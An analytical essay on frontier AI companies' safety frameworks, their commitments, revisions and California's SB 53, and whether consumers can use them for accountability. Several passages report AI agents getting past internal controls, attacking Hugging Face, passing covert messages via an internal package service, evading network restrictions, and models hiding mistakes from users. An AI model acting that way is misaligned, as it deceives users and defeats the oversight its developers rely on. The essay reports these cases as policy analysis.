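# AI companies' published safety frameworks as a means of accountability to consumers

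## What do AI companies publish about safety, and for whom?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, publish two main kinds of document about the models' dangers. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are mostly catastrophic, meaning they could cause mass casualties or very large damage. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or automate attacks on critical infrastructure. A model report describes what one model can do, how it performed in safety tests, and which safeguards the company has put around it. Safeguards are measures that limit severe harm, from training a model to refuse certain requests to protecting its files against theft.

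AI companies publish their safety frameworks under several titles, including "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework" (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Model reports are called "system cards" or "model cards", and in California law "transparency reports".

Anyone can read most of these documents online for free. People who use or pay for AI products might therefore look at what companies disclose and reward safer practice by choosing the more careful companies. This requires documents that consumers can use, and it is not clear that the first ones were written for them.

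### A promise and a finding

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the central passages in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model is Critical if it makes possible a new kind of severe threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI promises safeguards for such a model even during development.

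All of that concerns models in general. A model report has a named model in it. When OpenAI reported on deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, it addressed the same question about novices, and the answer was uncomfortable. Before OpenAI added mitigations, as METR quotes it, such models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". So a reader finds the line in the framework and the model's distance from the line in the report. (The wording of the line above dates from April 2025, shortly after the deep research report. The first version of the framework was in force at the time.)

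Readers can also look at what the company then did, and a later model is more instructive here. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI introduced new monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20%, and began rewriting the framework. In the breach, which happened in July, OpenAI's own AI agents got past internal controls and attacked Hugging Face, a software platform. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), gives a fuller account of the measures. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and it has held back a further model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These measures are roughly what a reader would hope to find, given OpenAI's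 2025 promise of safeguards during development. But the post is OpenAI's own account of its practice as a whole, and in the same year the company was rewriting the framework that readers would judge it against.

In version 2 of its framework, Meta commits to publishing a "model spec", a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no detailed specification for Meta's model Muse Spark in evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The passage the institute quotes sets no deadline, so Meta may not have broken its commitment. Even so, customers would have had no detailed specification to hold Muse Spark to.

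### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to the copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*.

Also in May 2024, governments turned the practice into something like an industry norm. On the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text in full. Each company agreed to publish, before the next summit, in France, a safety framework focused on severe risks, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If no mitigation could keep a model below those thresholds, the company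 would not develop or deploy it.

The commitments were voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning computer scientist, welcomed them in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and said that regulation would have to accompany them. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit: the chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025) noted that only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had been on the original list. Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks that same week, so the deadline seems to have prompted them to act.

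By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The last row of the table below comes from the Future of Life Institute's evidence of June 2026.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed, framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
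| Signed, published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Signed, no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Never signed, no framework | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek |

The count seems not to have changed since then. Stelling and colleagues still counted twelve in the March 2026 version of their study. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published frameworks, two years after promising to. The institute follows only nine companies, so it could have missed a late framework from one of the smaller signatories. It also asks companies to report how far they have implemented their frameworks. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they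 were still implementing theirs.

Published safety frameworks can change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Someone who chose Claude in January 2026 because of that policy relied on a version that Anthropic replaced the next month.

### Who was meant to read them

A framework's first readers are the company's own staff, who need to know which tests to run, what result counts as dangerous and who signs off. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the company bases its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They conclude that current frameworks serve a company's own work on risk better than they serve accountability to outsiders,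 because so much of the wording leaves the company free to decide later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. The natural reader of that documentation would be a reviewer with the power to stop the run.

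Governments often get more information than the public does. Under the Seoul text, companies may keep details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information, but they should still share those details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. California and the European Union have since written frameworks into law. California requires large developers to post theirs on their websites, whereas companies that sign the EU's code of practice supply theirs to a regulator, the EU AI Office. Mistral has signed the code, so the regulator may come to hold a document that Mistral's customers cannot read. The White House has its own voluntary scheme for testing new models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* reported in September 2026 that the testing framework is confidential and that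 neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part.

Researchers and campaigners are the third audience. METR hopes its list of frameworks will encourage "dialogue, comparison, and critique". Stelling and colleagues say that regulators, investors, civil society, and companies that build products on someone else's model could use an outside assessment of the frameworks, but they don't include ordinary customers in that list.

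It is unclear when, or whether, consumers became intended readers of these frameworks. The word "users" appears once in the Seoul commitments, in a promise to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. "The public" appears in a clause that asks companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risks. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, came closest to describing consumers as readers when he said in the UK government announcement that he expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". But members of the public can judge a company and vote for stricter laws without ever having been its customers. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the state's disclosure bill. The committee's *SB 53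 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the bill to an earlier attempt to prevent catastrophic harms, which is a different concern from whether a buyer got a sound product.

Some newer publications are easier for a layperson to follow. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the first six cases included models that hid mistakes from users, and any subscriber can see why that matters. OpenAI cautioned that the cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs, so a buyer cannot use them to judge whether ChatGPT is worse than its rivals.

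Anthropic publishes dated safety goals and announces when it has met them. In February 2026 it promised to build, by the start of 2027, an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced in October that the company had done so early. A reader without technical training can check the date against the promise, but whether the method is that good is harder to check because Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

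### Who counts as a consumer

"Consumer" covers people in quite different positions, and they differ mainly in what a company loses when they leave.

Free users can leave easily, and the company loses little immediate revenue when they do, though it loses a possible future subscriber and some of the popularity it shows to investors. Subscribers pay monthly and can cancel, so they are the group most people picture when they talk about consumer pressure. Business buyers pay for AI for their staff to use or to build into what they sell. A single contract can be worth more than thousands of subscriptions, and a large buyer can put questions to the developer that an individual cannot. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that builds on a frontier model may inherit operational and legal risks from it, which gives business buyers a reason of their own to read the safety documents.

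People have the least leverage when they use an AI model inside another company's product, such as a bank's help chat or a writing aid in office software. They may not know whose model it is. If they find out and object, they can only stop using the product or complain to the company that offers it, which did not write the safety framework and may not have read it.

### From disclosure to changed practice

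For any of these groups to hold an AI company to account, five things have to happen in order.

1. **Disclose.** The company publishes true and sufficiently complete information about its safety practice.
2. **Notice and understand.** Consumers learn that the information exists and grasp what it means.
3. **Compare.** They can tell from it which of two companies is the more careful.
4. **Switch.** Enough of them move their use or their money to that company, or credibly threaten to.
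5. **Respond.** The company that loses them changes its safety practice, and not just its advertising.

Accountability to consumers fails if any one of these steps fails. Even a perfect model report has no effect if nobody reads it, or if its readers have no safer product to move to. Partial failures also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a million subscribers. If one in ten learns anything about its safety record, one in ten of those compares it with a rival's, and one in ten of those leaves, the company loses 1,000 customers, or 0.1%, which it could easily mistake for normal weekly turnover.

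Journalists and rating bodies can read and compare safety frameworks on behalf of millions of consumers. Car safety works similarly, in that few buyers study crash tests but many have heard of the star ratings. A company may also act before it loses customers because it fears losing them. Even so, customers who cancel usually give no reason. Subscriber figures do not show whether they left over price, a rival's better model or alarm about safety, so a company that wants to believe the reason was price can do so unless the people who left say otherwise.

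## What do the safety frameworks commit companies to do?

A customer can hold a company to its safety framework only if the framework contains promises and the customer can tell whether the company kept them. The frameworks contain some promises of this kind, but many more statements that sound like promises but let the company decide later, in private, what they require.

Most frameworks have the same basic parts. A company names the risks it is worried about, defines a capability threshold for each, and tests its models to see how close they come. It then lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold, and sometimes the conditions under which the company would halt development. It also sets out who makes these decisions and how the framework can be changed. In December 2025, METR found that all twelve published frameworks included safeguards for release and some procedure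 for updates, but only eight included conditions for halting development. Seven companies committed to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. Any of the other five could respect every threshold and still miss a dangerous model because its tests were too weak.

### Risks, thresholds and tests

Most of the frameworks cover the risk of AI helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and six of the twelve cover AI that speeds up AI research. The other risks they cover vary. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). Cohere's includes insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are closer to the problems a business buyer might run into.

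Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage could make a later catastrophe more likely, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the field in which OpenAI's Astra reached the highest level on OpenAI's scale. Anthropic notes that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety, but customers worried about hacking would have to look outside the policy for a commitment.

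Companies that cover the same danger also define their thresholds using different users and baselines. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model would significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind, in the text METR quoted, considers attackers with low to medium resources and compares them with attackers who have no generative AI. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. If each company announces that its model is below its own threshold, a buyer can't tell which model is more dangerous.

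Anthropic used to set some details of its tests in advance. In October 2024 it replaced those details with a general requirement to make the case that a model is far enough from each threshold, explaining that its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It is sensible for testers to want that flexibility, but it means an outsider can't know before the results come in which result would count as dangerous.

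Anthropic comes closest to giving a number in its threshold for automated research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is a likely cause. "Dramatically" means to twice the earlier rate. For example, if computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that rate, two normal years of progress happen in one, and effective computing power grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

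In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but something else was keeping overall progress level. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Yet its firmest promises about outside review and delaying a model apply only to models that cross the threshold.

### One threshold, from test to safeguard

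The central rule of a framework is that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI publicly applied one of these rules to Astra's skill at cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

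On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, based on test results from the previous few days and experts' assessments. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI disclosed eleven days later that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest planned release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face breach at the same time, so the threshold was probably not the only reason for these pauses. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that, after more tests, it believed Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

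日本時事新聞 reports that by November, OpenAI's measures against cyber misuse included classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. OpenAI also looked for abusers across several accounts at once. Under a scheme called Daybreak, it offered the strongest cyber abilities only to defenders it had vetted.

An outsider can check much of this. The framework was public more than a year before the tests, OpenAI announced its first conclusion the day after reaching it, and independent testers can try to make the released model help with an attack. But OpenAI ran the decisive tests itself, judged the results, and decided how much protection was enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on ailabwatch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, had pointed out this last problem. The passages on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance that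 OpenAI had to reach, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic makes a firmer promise about known chemical and biological weapons. It will "maintain or improve on" a named set of protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for the purpose. Outsiders, some of them paid by Anthropic, can attack those classifiers to check roughly whether the company has kept to that standard. For the more advanced dangers, Anthropic mostly describes projects, reports and expectations, and says it cannot give guarantees.

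### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve a risk assessment only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

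OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, which can override it, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove. 日本時事新聞 adds that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. It is less clear who does the daily work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's break-up in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, and customers have no obvious way to find out who is right.

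Changing a framework is mostly an internal matter too. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect, but it doesn't promise a notice period. A business with a year-long contract could therefore learn of a weaker policy on the day it starts to apply.

OpenAI's rules are harder to follow because there are now two sets. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds of computing power, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The head of safety systems and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes to the new framework, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance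 Framework for enterprises*, and OpenAI assesses it at least once a year.

The status of OpenAI's older framework, the Preparedness Framework, is unsettled. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but the company still used it to judge Astra on 1 September. On 28 September OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify" its practices for training runs, which may or may not be the same project as the rewrite. The table therefore uses version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025.

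For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table lists the risks and stopping conditions that METR recorded in December 2025. These entries may be out of date, because the Future of Life Institute reports that the three companies have been updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approach. The last column for these companies draws on the institute's criticisms from summer 2026.

| Company and text | Risks covered | When it would stop | Who decides, or what is unclear |
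|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Promises a delay only if it is well ahead of rivals, or if all close rivals can show that they have contained the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | No release at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk; safeguards during development at Critical | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
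| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (as of December 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Has conditions for halting both development and deployment | Unclear which body can halt a release independently of executives |
| Meta (as of December 2025) | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | "We will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Needs a way to audit the framework |
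| xAI (as of December 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | Has conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development | No procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release |

Meta's promise was the plainest of these at the end of 2025, but it still left Meta to decide whether a model had reached the critical threshold and whether mitigation was impossible.

### Which words bind

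The verbs in a framework matter a good deal. These examples run from the easiest to check to the hardest:

- **"We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months"** (Anthropic). Anyone with a calendar can check this. A Risk Report covers the dangers of the company's models as a group and the reasons for continuing, and Anthropic must also disclose each redaction in the public version.
- **"We will commission a third-party review"** (Anthropic, about once a year). A customer can ask whether the review took place. But the clause contains no promise to publish the findings, and the reviewer looks at whether Anthropic followed its procedures, without judging whether the outcome was safe.
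- **"We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until"** the risk is sufficiently small (OpenAI). The first half is as firm as anyone could wish. Outsiders can see when OpenAI releases a model and read its model report, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.
- **"May utilize"** (xAI, about its own thresholds and metrics). xAI could ignore every measure on the list without contradicting this sentence.
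- **"Would strongly consider pausing"** (Anthropic, for situations in which it has made no promise to delay). A company can consider a pause, decide against it and tell nobody.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as large as pausing development. They also found it unclear who has the final say or a veto. They acknowledge that this flexibility may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. Anthropic makes a similar case for flexibility, and admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

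Commitments that use the word "will" can also be conditional. Anthropic writes that it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a clear lead, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that the lead is significant. Outsiders can't observe what a company believes about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic says the dated goals in its safety roadmap are "not hard commitments", but it keeps a public archive of the goals it has completed or changed. Because the dates and the archive are public, a customer can learn more from these goals than from the promise to delay.

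### What the frameworks leave out

Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers they had not already thought of. They name a few categories of danger, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and test for those.

July's breach illustrates what a fixed list can miss. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they left each other messages by writing files to an internal service for managing software packages, 日本時事新聞 reports. A standard test of hacking skill might not reveal such improvised cooperation. OpenAI now has several of its strongest models work together to try to break out of their enclosures. This is much closer to an open-ended search, but OpenAI described it in a post about current practice, and it can change that practice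 more easily than a framework.

The frameworks also lack a measurable risk tolerance, meaning a stated maximum probability of a given amount of harm that the company will accept. A hypothetical example is a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 per year that the company's models contribute to an event that kills 1,000 people. The company could then choose a measurable warning sign for each danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once the sign appears. Readers could also see if the company raised its limit to 1 in 10,000. Companies instead use words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which they can interpret more loosely over time without changing the text.

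It may be too early to ask for good numbers. Even the strongest frameworks did badly on this part of the assessment, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development. For loss of control over an AI system, companies mostly describe research they hope to do, and they have no established safeguard to copy.

That excuse is weaker for independent checks, because other industries have had auditors and risk officers for decades. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies got no credit for involving internal auditors. Outside review is also limited. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to ask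 for a review at other times.

Some companies have since gone beyond their frameworks here. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, which makes the arrangement a real check, at least while the pilot lasts.

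All of SaferAI's findings concern what companies wrote down. A vague framework would do badly in the study even if the company was careful, and a well-written one could do well even if the company was careless. This makes the findings a weaker measure of how safe the companies are, but that matters less here because customers can only hold a company to what it has put in writing.

### How the promise to pause changed

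Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained an unusually plain promise. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The word "acceptable" was still vague, but the promise did not depend on what anyone else did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, announced on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026), now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The stronger requirements are in the recommendations, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

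Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause applies in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections match theirs.

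Anthropic has not promised to delay if three companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is the kind of race people usually have in mind when they worry about competition. In April 2026 it clarified that it "may consider" pausing in such cases, and the current text uses the slightly stronger "would strongly consider".

Anthropic had loosened smaller promises before. In October 2024 it doubled the longest gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter gap had led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next security standard had to stop. It argued that stolen models were a minor part of the danger compared with users who got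 around the safeguards. That argument may well be right, but critics are suspicious of the timing, because Anthropic first applied the standard later that month, to Claude Opus 4.

Some revisions added obligations. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework introduced the Risk Reports and the roadmap, and the company now commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic probably wouldn't have volunteered that commitment if it wanted only to escape scrutiny.

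OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. They called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined frameworks "across the board".

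The institute is not a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. Readers can check what the panel says about Anthropic, though, because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of versions of its framework with the changes marked. Stelling and colleagues say that without such a record, and the reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is lowering its standards.

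### Is a promise worth anything if the company can revise it?

Anthropic's main defence is that a lone pause might make the world less safe. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument for catastrophic risk, because a pandemic that someone started with a rival's model would also kill Claude subscribers. But Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected a conflict, and it writes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

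Anthropic also says that it drew some early thresholds badly. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger protections. By October 2024 the company had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not need those protections. It later found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". A company should be able to redraw a threshold rather than spend months satisfying a requirement that addresses the wrong danger, but that doesn't explain why a better threshold should bind the company only when rivals behave in a certain way.

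GovAI, the research institute whose director hoped in 2024 that the Seoul commitments would help the public judge companies, takes a middle position. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it concludes that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments "that won't be followed in practice". It values the new reports, although they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

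Stelling and colleagues describe how companies could keep taking on more risk without violating their safety frameworks. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. If two companies each allow themselves a little more risk whenever the other has already taken it, a small increase by one lets the other match it, which gives the first grounds for another increase.

I think the critics are right where customers are concerned, even if Anthropic is right about one company pausing alone. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. If the company can rewrite the promise before then, anyone who chose the product because of it was trusting the company's intentions. When the company is open about this, buyers at least know the promise may change, but they still have nothing to enforce.

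OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some work since then. After an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, 日本時事新聞 reports. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI for research on future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular danger, and called the setbacks "costly".

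These choices are better evidence of willingness than any sentence in a framework, because the companies give something up by making them, but the companies still make them voluntarily and on their own terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry has to slow down but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic plans a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the policy includes a delay that has a trigger outsiders can observe and that applies whatever rivals do, customers would regain some of what version 3.0 removed.

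## Which commitments does the law enforce?

Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has allowed California to seek a fine from a large AI company that breaks its own safety framework. This power is unusual because each company writes the rules that the state enforces against it. Older consumer laws may cover some safety claims that SB 53 does not. Under most of these laws, though, a public official has to bring the case, and a customer who thinks a company has broken a commitment can do little more than complain.

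### What California requires

The act covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later work such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a covered company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under these definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a company with only smaller models is outside the act regardless of its revenue, and a covered company with revenue of $500 million or less has only the lighter duties.

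Every covered company must publish a model report by the time it releases a new model. The report only has to give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, plus a website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card they would have published anyway.

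Large developers must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It must describe how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protecting the model against theft, and the risks of using their own models internally.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Always on the company's website, with a review at least once a year |
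| Material change to the framework, with reasons | The public | Within 30 days of the change |
| Model report | The public | By the model's release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
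| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

Customers can read the documents a company publishes, but incident reports go to the state and, like the summaries on internal use, are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so a subscriber could learn that incidents happened but not whether the company was OpenAI or Google. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review reports from companies, but it "may" review those from everyone else.

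The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model, or having one stolen, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

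July's attack on Hugging Face is an awkward case for these definitions. No injuries were reported, and no public account put the damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI's duty to report the attack may therefore have depended on whether the agents had deceived the company in the way the definitions require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report broadly favourable to SB 53, argues that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the report comes from people close to both the state and the developers.

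Companies may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years, so the attorney general can ask for it later. Customers see only the description and have no way to check it against the full version.

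A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a banned false statement, or doesn't comply with its own framework. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. The penalty doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish reports and avoid misleading statements. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the act gives customers no private right of action to seek it themselves.

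The legislature's findings mention protecting consumers and suggest that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", but the rest of the act contains no mechanism for promoting competition. Presumably buyers are meant to read the companies' published documents and draw their own conclusions.

### The company writes the rule

SB 53 requires large developers to address certain topics in their safety frameworks but sets almost no minimum for what they must promise on each. If a company promises to test its models every three months and waits five, it has clearly broken its promise. If it promises to test "as appropriate", the attorney general would have to prove that waiting five months was inappropriate. The law therefore gives companies a reason to remove specific promises, which are the ones customers could use to hold them accountable.

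A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document from the one the state enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary safety policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it. The voluntary policy contains the commitment to regular Risk Reports and the conditional promise to delay a model. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold, so a customer who reads only the voluntary policy misses a commitment that the state can enforce. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework.

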